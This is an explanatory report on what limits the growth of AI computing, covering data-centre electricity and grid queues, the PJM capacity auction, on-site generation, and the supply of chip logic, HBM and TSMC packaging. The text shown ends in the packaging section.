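# Power, chips or memory: what limits the growth of AI computing, and how long-running agents change demand

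## What limits AI computing, and how a limit is recognised

AI computing, or "compute", is the calculation that specialised chips do to create and run artificial-intelligence models. It needs electricity, buildings, logic chips to do the arithmetic and memory to feed those chips data, in fairly fixed proportions. For several years companies have wanted more AI computing than suppliers could deliver, and analysts disagree about whether electricity, logic chips or memory limits the total. The answer matters because building more power stations or making more chips adds no computing if another input is in short supply.

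### From power plant to token

A data centre is a warehouse full of computers, with its own transformers and cooling plant. Its electricity comes from the public grid or from generators on the site, usually gas turbines. In *Trends in AI* (November 2026), the research institute Epoch AI, which compiles public data on the industry, estimated that the very largest sites take about two years to build.

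AI computing runs on accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google (whose chip is called the TPU), Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own. An accelerator's two main parts are logic, which does the calculating, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, placed beside the logic so that data arrives quickly. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all the advanced logic. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the HBM and ship it to TSMC, which combines the parts in a step called advanced packaging. Both TSMC and the memory makers rely on printing machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to build. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, output along this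 chain grows only as fast as the slowest link. Production also takes months. Epoch AI estimates that the logic is made about 16 weeks before a finished accelerator ships, and packaged about eight weeks before.

Accelerators go into servers, together with ordinary processors, storage and the cabling that lets the chips work as one machine. Nvidia's GB200 system, for example, links 72 accelerators in one rack. The server processes a user's question as tokens, which are chunks of text of about three-quarters of an English word each, and generates the answer one token at a time.

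This last step is inference, the running of a finished model. Training comes before it and adjusts the model on enormous amounts of text until it predicts well. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent training run at the frontier at around 10²⁶ calculations and a chatbot's reply at around 10¹⁴, so one run takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies. Developers use several times more computing on experiments and abandoned models than on the final run. In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half its computing for research and training and about half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Training and inference compete for much the same machines.

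### What one gigawatt supports

A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate at which a site uses or could use electricity, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures the energy it uses over a period. One gigawatt running continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. Real sites stop for maintenance and have slack hours. Epoch AI puts their average draw at 60–80% of capacity, so a gigawatt of capacity uses 5.3–7.0 TWh a year.

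Less than half of that electricity reaches the accelerators. Epoch AI worked out the share in December 2025 for a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak load. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside it. Network switches and management machines raise the total by a further factor of 1.14. Cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion, the facility overhead, multiply it by 1.4:

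1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.44, and 1 ÷ 2.44 ≈ 41%

A current accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load and needs about 2,440 watts at the site's meter, so 1 GW supports roughly 410,000 accelerators. The number falls to about 290,000 for a chip that draws 1,400 watts. If an announced gigawatt covers only IT power, meaning the computers without their cooling, it supports some 570,000 of the 1,000-watt chips.

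Other published shares are higher. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives GPUs 50–60% of the energy used in the largest cloud companies' data centres, and the think tank Brookings gives whole servers about 75% in large sites built for AI. Cooling explains much of the gap. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes an overhead factor of about 1.2 instead of 1.4 for operators such as Google and Amazon. Using 1.2 in the calculation above raises the GPU share to 48% and the server share to 73%, and 1 GW then supports about 480,000 accelerators. The rest of the gap may come from comparing peak power with energy over a year, since cooling systems use the most power on the hottest days. A GPU share of about 40% is fair for sizing a grid connection, but probably a little low for estimating a year's energy.

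### How much exists

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the 31 GW that New York State draws at its yearly peak. It added up the rated maximum power of all the chips that the five largest designers had sold, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover everything around the chips. The estimate assumes that every chip runs at maximum power, and it includes chips that buyers had received but not yet plugged in. The chips alone account for about 12 GW, or about 600 watts for each of the roughly 20 million shipped. That average is well below the 1,000 watts of a current model because the total includes many older and smaller chips. The 30 GW estimate is well above an earlier projection of 21 GW for 2025 in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency.

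Epoch AI also has a newer estimate, made by tracking individual sites through satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. In November 2026, its list of 96 operating AI data centres had 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW with overhead. The list keeps growing, and another snapshot has 99 sites and 20.4 GW. The largest site, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has about 1 GW of IT power. The estimate for any one site may be off by a factor of 1.4 or more.

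In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites then on its list covered 44% of global AI computing. Scaling up in proportion suggests a rough estimate of 45 GW in operation worldwide in late 2026. Accounting for the sites added since September would lower this estimate, but the big new sites probably hold more efficient chips than the rest of the world's stock, and accounting for that would raise it.

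The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026. Electricity use has grown more slowly because leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. But their cost per calculation has fallen at about the same rate, so a dollar spent on AI chips still buys hardware that draws about as much power as before, and demand for power rises as spending on chips rises.

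### The binding constraint

If computing needs its inputs in fixed proportions, the amount that can be added in a year is

new computing = min ( S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, … , Sₙ/aₙ )

where S is the new supply of an input and a is the amount of that input that one unit of computing needs. Each fraction gives the computing that one input would allow if all the others were free and unlimited. The smallest fraction sets the total, and the input it belongs to is the binding constraint. Course material from Stanford presents the idea as Liebig's law of the minimum, an old rule in farming by which the scarcest nutrient determines the size of the harvest.

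Take invented figures for one year, with the accelerator as the unit of computing:

| Input | New supply | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at the site | 12.2 GW | 2.44 kW | 5.0 million |
| Logic | 6 million sets | 1 set | 6.0 million |
| HBM | 32 million stacks | 8 stacks | 4.0 million |
| Packaging | 4.5 million slots | 1 slot | 4.5 million |

The industry can build 4 million accelerators, limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If governments and utilities doubled the new electricity to 24.4 GW, there would be power for 10 million accelerators but memory for only 4 million. The industry would still build 4 million, and idle power would rise from 2.4 GW to 14.6 GW. If memory makers instead raised output by half, enough for 6 million accelerators, the total would rise only to 4.5 million, where packaging would become the limit.

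The formula is easy to misapply to growth rates. Stanford's classroom calculator identifies the limit as the input whose supply grows most slowly, which is electricity on its default settings. This is right only if no input starts with a surplus. In the invented example, if power grew by 15% a year and HBM by 28%, HBM would still allow fewer accelerators than power after two years, because power started with a surplus.

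The proportions are also less fixed than the formula implies. A more efficient chip needs less electricity for the same work, which has the same effect as a larger power supply. The proportions also depend on the type of work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes a version of the same rule inside a server, where a step takes roughly as long as the slower of two tasks, doing the calculations and moving the data. When a server reads a prompt, the calculations usually take longer and the memory connection has capacity to spare. When it writes the answer, moving the data usually takes longer, because the server must fetch the model's stored numbers from HBM again for each new round of tokens. A company whose models mostly write long answers and one whose models mostly read long documents could therefore buy the same chip and run into different limits.

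### Signs that an input binds

Companies do not publish their stocks or order books in full, so outsiders cannot see most of the quantities in the formula and have to rely on indirect signs of a limit.

Price is the most visible sign of a limit. When buyers compete for an input whose supply can't grow quickly, its seller can charge more, which is how Stanford's course material explains Nvidia's very high profit margins. In 2025 demand for AI chips also pushed up the price of memory for phones, cars and game consoles, and that December a Micron executive called the shortfall "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" of a 25-year career. Memory sellers have reasons to talk up scarcity, so the price rise is better evidence than the remark. Prices can also mislead, because they can rise for other reasons. Wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76%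 more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but by Ostrovsky's account an independent market monitor traced at most a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers blame the grid operator's faulty forecasts for much of the rest. Prices rose far less in Texas, which also has many new data centres.

Unused supplies of the other inputs are stronger evidence of which input is the limit. Finished accelerators sit in warehouses if electricity is the limit, and buildings with live power connections stand partly empty if accelerators are. Comparing the two Epoch AI totals should show the gap between chips sold and chips running, but the high end of most of Epoch's chip-sales estimates is about twice the low end, so the comparison could miss a large number of unused chips.

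The share of an input's world supply that AI already uses is a related clue. Epoch AI estimated from sales, stocks and chip specifications that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic. It concluded that packaging and HBM were the main limits on making AI chips that year. The low share is persuasive evidence that logic was not a main limit, because AI buyers had room to outbid the makers of phones, laptops and other products, which used the other 88% of the wafers. The high shares are weaker evidence on their own. HBM and this kind of packaging exist mainly to serve AI accelerators, so AI's share would be close to 100% even in a glut. Price evidence is also needed to show a shortage.

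Buyers also reveal the constraint by what they will pay to get around it. Developers that could not get grid connections have installed their own gas turbines, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used them to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days. Such a purchase makes sense because electricity is cheap next to the chips it runs, so even an expensive source of power costs less than leaving the hardware dark. It shows that the grid queue was costly. It shows equally that money could shorten the wait, which makes it poor evidence for electricity as a lasting limit. TSMC's customers have found no such way round. The company announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion that year, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

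Caps on customers' use of an AI service are a less specific sign. They indicate that the provider is short of computing, but not which input is causing the shortage.

### Why the answer varies

Chips are much easier to move between regions than electricity. If a shortage of grid connections stops a project in Virginia, the same accelerators can go to Texas, so a local power shortage limits the world's total AI computing only when there are too few good sites worldwide. By contrast, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) affects every buyer of accelerators at once.

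Trade rules can divide even the chip market between countries. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI computing since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip from 2022, into China by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of all the country's AI computing. Buyers take that kind of risk for an input they cannot get otherwise, which in China is the accelerator.

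Limits also differ between companies in the same country. Google designs its own chips and owns its data centres, so it deals directly with utilities and with TSMC. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud providers, so they run short of rented capacity, whatever causes the provider's shortage. They can also rent a rival's spare capacity, as Anthropic has done with SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Money is another input that could limit both renters and owners. Epoch AI forecast in June 2026 that the capital spending of five large cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow within months, though its August 2026 study of Anthropic found finance unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

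The main limit on AI computing changes over time because suppliers expand at different speeds and relieving one shortage exposes the next. Two recent judgements from Epoch AI are compatible because they concern different stages. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025, which affects how many accelerators factories can make. In July 2026, Ostrovsky described AI companies as held up by grid connections, which affect how soon they can switch their accelerators on.

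## Electricity: generation, grid connections and on-site power

The biggest battery factories in the United States draw about 115 megawatts (MW), and the first phase of TSMC's chip plant in Arizona will draw about 200 MW, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). The computers at Amazon's New Carlisle site can draw about 1,037 MW, excluding cooling. Grid operators designed their procedures for much smaller customers, when demand hardly grew, which is a large part of why AI companies wait for electricity.

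### The growth of single sites

In January 2019 the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity was Summit, a US government machine in Tennessee, at 13 MW. By 2025 xAI's Colossus in Memphis used 280 MW, according to Epoch AI. In *AI energy use*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the record for a single site's IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months. Power at the largest site therefore grows about 2.3-fold a year and computing about 3.3-fold, so each watt supports some 43% more computing every year, which is close to the yearly gain in chip efficiency.

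Construction already under way points to slower growth. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's November 2026 list is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power due in the second quarter of 2028. That would be a little over twice today's record after about 18 months, or one doubling every 16 months. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW in 2028 and OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico 1,750 MW. A bigger site could still appear, because the list includes only projects that have started construction, but building one takes about two years, so its developers would have to break ground almost immediately.

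The largest power station in the United States can generate about 7 GW, which sets a rough ceiling on the power available to a single site. Ostrovsky estimates that training a leading model could take 10 GW by 2030 if trends continue. Developers could split a training run between sites linked by fibre-optic cable, which would let a company use several smaller grid connections instead of one very large one. In October 2025 Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI worked through a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though they expected companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

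### How a site gets its power

A developer starts by asking the local utility for a connection, stating where and when it needs power and how many megawatts. Many grid operators now require a large deposit and proof that the developer controls the land.

Engineers then add the new customer to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand. If any line or transformer would overload, they list the upgrades that would prevent it and estimate the cost. The developer can drop out at this point. If it continues, the engineers design the physical connection and quote a price for it. The utility begins to build only after the developer accepts this quote and the two sides sign an agreement.

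Building the connection may require new high-voltage lines and nearly always requires a substation, where large transformers lower the voltage to a level the site's equipment can handle. Manufacturers make the biggest transformers to order. Supplies of transformers and gas turbines have tightened, according to the International Energy Agency's report *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The last step is energisation, when the utility tests the equipment and switches on the supply, which can happen in stages. Colossus reportedly had only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024.

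A site's speed-to-power is the time from the start of this process to the arrival of electricity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. Waits are shorter in other, less crowded regions. The best national figures are for power plants, which go through a separate but similar queue. Works in Progress puts the median plant's wait at 55 months in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005. For agreements signed in 2023, the studies and negotiations alone took a median of 34 months. Data centres may wait more or less time than power plants, but a wait near these figures is longer than the two years it takes to put up the buildings.

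The queue is slow partly because joining it costs little. Grid operators take requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for the studies, so developers file speculative requests or submit the same project in several places to compare the results. Power developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000. Each withdrawal can disrupt the projects behind it, because engineers had assumed that the withdrawn project would pay for certain upgrades and must redo their calculations. One 242 MW wind farm's share of the upgrade costs rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it had begun operating. Most grids have begun to study projects in batches, which limits the disruption when one is withdrawn.

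Phantom requests also make the queue a poor guide to demand. In October 2025, data centres were asking to connect 143.5 GW to ERCOT, the grid that supplies most of Texas. ERCOT's record demand from all customers was 85.9 GW at the time.

### Too few connections or too few power stations

CSIS and Works in Progress both call electricity the main obstacle to AI computing in the United States, but they disagree about why. Works in Progress argues that the country has enough electricity but cannot get it to data centres. CSIS finds effectively no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of dependable generation in the same region.

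The disagreement is mostly about which hours matter. Grids have plenty of idle plant for most of the year but lack capacity in the few hours of highest demand. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half the time in 2024. Much of what developers have built recently helps little in the peak hours. CSIS applied estimates from PJM, the largest US grid operator, of how much of each plant's output will be available when the grid most needs it. The estimates are 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. At those rates, one dependable gigawatt takes about 1.3 GW of gas plant or 7.7 GW of solar panels. Nominal US generating capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, while dependable capacity stagnated and may have shrunk.

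Slow connections also cause part of the generation shortage, since new power plants must queue as well. Works in Progress estimates that if PJM had connected just 30% of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more, its 2025 auction would have cost 63% less. More power stations and faster connections complement each other, because a new plant adds nothing until it is connected and a new connection adds little at peak hours if no plant can serve it.

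Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there treated power as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). This is one visitor's impression, but it is consistent with accelerators being the scarce input in China.

### The PJM auction

PJM serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, and its territory includes Northern Virginia. It buys electricity by the hour and also holds capacity auctions, in which power station owners promise that their plants will be available in a future year. Large customers can also sell a promise to cut their use. PJM measures both in unforced capacity, which for a plant is its full output reduced to account for the chance that it will not be running when the grid needs it.

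The latest auction, in July 2026, covered the year that begins in June 2028. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) puts the requirement at 156,013 MW and the amount secured at 149,182 MW, including capacity that some utilities arranged outside the auction. The shortfall was 6,831 MW, or 4.4%, up from 6,516 MW in the previous auction. According to PJM (2026), these were the first two auctions in which the whole region fell short.

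| Year of supply | Price per MW-day | Reserve margin secured | Reserve margin PJM wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The reserve margin is the capacity that PJM holds beyond the highest demand it expects. PJM sets its target so that supply should fail to meet demand on only one day in ten years. Missing the target makes blackouts more likely, but not certain. The table shows a shortfall because the margin fell by almost six points in four years while PJM raised its target by more than two points. In 2025/26, PJM changed how it rates plants, so margins before and after the change are only roughly comparable.

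Growth in forecast demand, mostly from data centres and other large customers, explains about 1,300 MW of the 3,613 MW rise in PJM's capacity requirement between the last two auctions. The other 2,300 MW or so came from an increase in the factor by which PJM multiplies forecast demand to get the capacity it needs. Data centres matter much more over a longer period. PJM blamed the previous shortfall on an unprecedented surge in their demand, combined with supply-chain trouble.

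Supply is more worrying. A price more than eleven times that of 2024/25 attracted 317 MW of new generation and 208 MW of improvements to existing plants, a total of 525 MW, down from 774 MW the year before. PJM rejected some capacity offered above the $325 price cap, but accepting every offer would still have left it about 5,550 MW short. New supply was low partly because PJM held the auction 23 months ahead instead of the usual more than three years, which left investors little time to build.

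PJM's remedy is a one-off purchase of new capacity under contracts of up to 15 years, at an average price of up to $555 per MW-day. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, accepted most of the plan in September 2026 but suspended it for five months over who should pay. The plants need not run until the year starting in June 2032, so the purchase cannot add much capacity for 2028 (National Law Review, *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*). PJM revised the plan in October and now intends to open bidding on 1 March 2027, after recalculating the shortfall (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026).

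The recalculation could greatly reduce the 6,831 MW figure. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may need to buy as little as 630 MW, because local utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). PJM had already cut its own forecast of demand growth in January 2026, shortly after a record-priced auction (Kleinman Center, *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth*). Forecasts can fall because projects were never real, or because real projects are delayed by a lack of chips, transformers or permits. In the second case, the shortage would return when the projects arrive. Until PJM recalculates, 6,831 MW is best read as the gap between its supply and the demand that utilities, in early 2026, expected from data centres.

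### Gas turbines, solar panels and other ways round the queue

A developer that cannot wait for the grid can generate its own electricity. In Memphis, xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines to run Colossus until the utility finished its upgrades, and planned to keep them afterwards for emergencies. The turbines could produce about 50% more than the 280 MW the site used. A site that runs mainly on its own power needs spare generators because it has little other supply when one stops. According to Works in Progress, 62% of data centres are considering some form of off-grid supply.

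xAI was fast because it rented generators small enough to travel by road. These cost far more per unit of electricity than a large power station, and the world has only so many of them to rent. Large turbines come from a few manufacturers, chiefly GE, Mitsubishi and Siemens, whose order books already stretched past 2028 when CSIS wrote in 2025. Building a gas plant can take as little as a year once the turbine arrives, but CSIS thought that a project ordering one then was unlikely to run before 2030. Developers with earlier orders are better placed. Meta, for instance, planned gas plants to supply its 2 GW site in Louisiana, and ExxonMobil announced 1.5 GW of gas generation that would serve data centres without any link to the grid.

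Gas turbines also pollute the surrounding air with nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease. xAI's turbines reportedly ran without pollution controls, and in a 2025 analysis for *TIME*, University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. Turbines far from homes cause less of this harm. Grid power often comes from gas too, but usually from plants with taller chimneys and better pollution controls.

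Solar panels are quick to install and need no fuel, and American developers added a record 30 GW in 2024. In a sunny place such as Texas, a panel produces about 20% of its maximum output averaged over the year, so supplying a data centre with a constant 1 GW takes about 5 GW of panels, plus roughly 16–18 GWh of batteries to last through the night. Most grid batteries run for only a few hours, and even a large set would not cover a cloudy week. Companies therefore tend to combine solar with gas. Stargate's site at Abilene, Texas, has its own gas turbines and buys solar and battery power from elsewhere on the Texas grid.

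Data-centre operators had conditional agreements for 45 GW of small nuclear reactors by the IEA's latest count, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but CSIS expects no significant output from new designs before the mid-2030s. Restarting closed reactors is quicker. Microsoft's deal to reopen a unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania should bring 835 MW back in 2028, though few other closed reactors are fit to restart. Utilities are also keeping old coal plants open for longer, which helps data centres indirectly because a utility that retires a plant must replace its output before it can use new generation to supply new customers.

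### Flexible load

Because grids run short in only a few hours a year, a data centre that cut its use in those hours could in principle connect without waiting for new power stations. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could recover 76 GW of spare capacity if data centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. The figure matches the main result of *Rethinking Load Growth*, a February 2025 study by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University. They compared hourly demand in 22 large grid regions with the peaks those regions had already met, and calculated how much constant new demand the regions could add if it were cut back whenever the total would have exceeded those peaks.

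A 0.25% reduction equals only about 22 hours a year of complete shutdown, or 44 hours at half power. Equipment and buildings for 1 GW cost roughly $32 billion, or $6.4 billion a year over an assumed five-year life, so losing 0.25% of a year's use wastes about $16 million. Sites with backup generators might not have to stop computing at all.

Supplying the new data centres for the other 99.75% of the year is a more serious difficulty. At 76 GW, they would use about 660 TWh a year, roughly a sixth of present US electricity demand. Existing plants would have to run for many more hours to produce it, but they need time off for repairs. Owners schedule repairs for the mild months, when a constant new load would still need power. PJM faced a similar problem in October 2026, when warm weather arrived while many plants were down for maintenance. It told owners to postpone repairs, and the US Department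 of Energy issued an emergency order, as T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* reports. Spare generating capacity across a region also doesn't relieve an overloaded line near a particular site. So 76 GW is an upper limit on the new load that flexibility would let existing plants supply, and existing wires could probably carry a good deal less.

Operators must also be able to cut their power use on request. This is difficult during training, which keeps a very large number of chips working in step for weeks, and Ostrovsky says data centres would already be offering this flexibility if it were easy. Regulation is a further obstacle. PJM proposed to connect large customers that brought no new generation, provided they agreed to cut their use ahead of grid emergencies. FERC rejected this on 9 October 2026, finding that it would intrude on the states' control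 of retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large customers. FERC did approve a registry of customers that use 50 MW or more, from which PJM should at least learn where they are and how fast they plan to grow.

Texas already has a version of this arrangement for power plants, called "connect and manage". A new plant can start selling power before the grid upgrades are complete if it accepts that ERCOT may switch it off when lines are full. According to Works in Progress, this is a large part of why projects get through ERCOT's queue faster than through any other. Elsewhere in the country, developers can usually choose similar terms but mostly don't, because they would lose capacity payments.

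### What money can hurry

In December 2025 Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, because companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the electricity, which costs far less.

The arithmetic supports them. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the 8.76 million megawatt-hours that a constant gigawatt uses in a year cost:

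8.76 million × $60 ≈ $0.53 billion a year

By comparison, Epoch AI puts New Carlisle's capital cost at $35 billion for about 1.1 GW, or $32 billion per gigawatt. Stargate's Abilene site, at well over $40 billion for 1.2 GW, costs slightly more per gigawatt. Both figures include the buildings and cooling, so the computing equipment alone costs somewhat less. Spread over five years, $32 billion is $6.4 billion a year, and electricity adds about 8% to that. If the price of electricity doubled, the site's yearly cost would rise by less than 8%.

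Delay is far more expensive, because a gigawatt of idle equipment loses about $6.4 billion of its value in a year, on the same five-year assumption. To start a year sooner, its owner could pay up to an extra $730 per megawatt-hour, twelve times the normal price, and still come out ahead. This calculation assumes that the owner has already bought the chips, whereas a company that expects a long wait can delay its order. Even so, the cost of delay explains why PJM's prices do not deter data centres. For a gigawatt, a price of $325 per MW-day comes to about $0.12 billion a year, and even the $555 of the special purchase comes to only $0.2 billion.

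Critics of the argument reply that money cannot shorten every queue, since a developer cannot pay to move up a first-come, first-served list. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast lane, which would let the most valuable projects go ahead and discourage phantom requests, but most grids that have a fast lane choose entrants by a scoring system. A high bid for a gas turbine may secure an earlier delivery date by making another buyer wait longer, but the world's supply of turbines won't grow until manufacturers expand their factories. PJM's auction is the clearest case in which price did not bring supply in time, although the price cap and short notice make it a harsh test.

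The cost-share argument is strong for a single company with plenty of cash. It is also strong for the whole industry in the long run, because high prices eventually fund more factories and power lines. It is weaker for the industry over the next two or three years, when companies are mainly competing for turbines, transformers and grid connections that already exist or are on order. This does not establish whether chips are even scarcer.

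### Local opposition

A developer with money, turbines and a grid agreement still needs permission to build. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, named political opposition as one of three tightening domestic limits on American data centres, alongside grid capacity and permitting rules. Some places have imposed moratoria, which temporarily stop new data centres. Lawsuits claim that these moratoria are unconstitutional, according to a story in the climate publication Heatmap that the newsletter Faster, Please! listed. If the courts agree, local governments will lose the power to impose moratoria but will still be able to refuse planning permission for individual projects.

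Residents object to turbine fumes, as in Memphis, and fear higher bills. The evidence on bills is mixed. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where demand grew tended to have lower average retail prices, and that prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. A new customer can lower everyone's bill by sharing the fixed cost of lines with spare capacity. Once those lines are full and the utility must build more, a new customer can raise other customers' bills unless the utility charges it for the construction.

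PJM has moved towards the second situation. The cost of its auctions rose from $2.2 billion for 2024/25 to $16.4 billion for 2028/29, though many buyers have contracts that shield them from part of the increase. The region's governors and the White House agreed on principles in January 2026, and PJM now proposes to charge areas for its special purchase in proportion to the growth of their large customers. If that works, households will have less reason to object. Data centres can easily afford the charge.

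Developers can also build elsewhere. CSIS, using industry data, expected 29 states to more than double their data-centre capacity by 2030, with most of the investment going to places where permits and land are easy to get, such as Texas and the Southeast. Developers have the most freedom in locating sites that only train models, because no user is waiting for an answer, while sites that serve users have more reason to stay near the network hubs of Northern Virginia, where the queue for grid connections is longest.

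## Logic chips and packaging

A data centre that has power and planning permission still needs accelerators. The packaging that joins logic to memory ran short first, in late 2024, and the most advanced logic chips ran short in 2026.

### From wafer to accelerator

A logic wafer starts as a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer of circuitry onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the pattern into the surface or fill it with metal. The factory, or fab, repeats this for dozens of layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes machines that print with it.

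Each generation of the process is named in nanometres, but the number is a label and does not give the size of every feature, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC has sold 3-nanometre wafers since 2023 and began mass production of 2-nanometre ones in late 2025. Chips made with a newer generation do the same calculation with less silicon and electricity. Designers must redo much of their work to move a finished design to another generation.

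A lithography machine can print about 850 square millimetres in one exposure, which caps the size of a die, the piece of silicon that becomes one chip. About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. Some will have a flaw, and the larger the die, the more likely it is to have one. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains its estimates of chip components, puts the usable share at 50–85%. Nvidia's 2026 accelerator, Rubin, uses two of these very large dies, so if 65% are usable, a wafer makes:

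60 × 0.65 ÷ 2 ≈ 19 accelerators

At Epoch AI's price of about $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer, each accelerator contains roughly $1,000 of logic.

Testing the dies and cutting them out takes another one to four weeks. TSMC then places the working dies beside stacks of HBM on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that carries short, dense wiring between them, and mounts the interposer on a larger base called the substrate. TSMC calls this process chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. If the packaging fails, TSMC loses both the logic dies and the HBM. Packaging succeeds 95–99% of the time with the simpler version of CoWoS. The version for Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, which joins several dies, had a lower success rate at first but improved after a design fix in late 2024.

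Interposers are also cut from 300-millimetre wafers, and they are getting larger. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the size of the largest printable die and is working on versions nine and fourteen times the die's size, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), a summary of the company's October results call. By area alone, a wafer has room for at most 16 packages of the current size or five of the largest. A packaging line that switched to the largest size and handled the same number of wafers each month would therefore produce about a third as many accelerators, though each would do much more computing.

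### Who used the capacity in 2024 and 2025

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity or the share of its wafers that goes to AI, so Epoch AI estimates them. For logic, it starts from the revenue that TSMC reports for each process. In the last quarter of 2025, 3-nanometre wafers brought in $8.01 billion:

$8.01 billion ÷ $20,000 ≈ 400,000 wafers

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, so the world total was about 445,000. For packaging, Epoch AI uses industry estimates of monthly capacity at the end of 2024 (35,000–40,000 wafers) and 2025 (65,000–75,000 wafers) and assumes steady growth in between.

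It then estimates how much of this output went into accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It moves each sale back by two months or so, to when the factories did the work. It adds chips that the companies had made but not sold, including 600,000–700,000 of Nvidia's H20s, a model for the Chinese market that US export rules blocked in April 2025. Finally, it converts chips into wafers:

wafers used = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share of good dies × share of good packages)

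By this method, the four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS output in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share fell to 83–86% for the rest of 2025, as TSMC nearly doubled its capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) therefore concludes that packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and that HBM was the bottleneck after that.

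The fall from 99% to about 84% is only moderate evidence that packaging became easier to get. The other 16% includes AI chips from designers that Epoch AI does not track and any idle machines. The 99% is also uncertain, since in many of Epoch AI's simulations of that quarter the four designers used more packaging than TSMC could supply. Reports from mid-2025 are more informative. They show that stocks of the simpler CoWoS were building up while the version for Blackwell stayed scarce, so packaging did become easier to get, but not for Nvidia's best-selling product.

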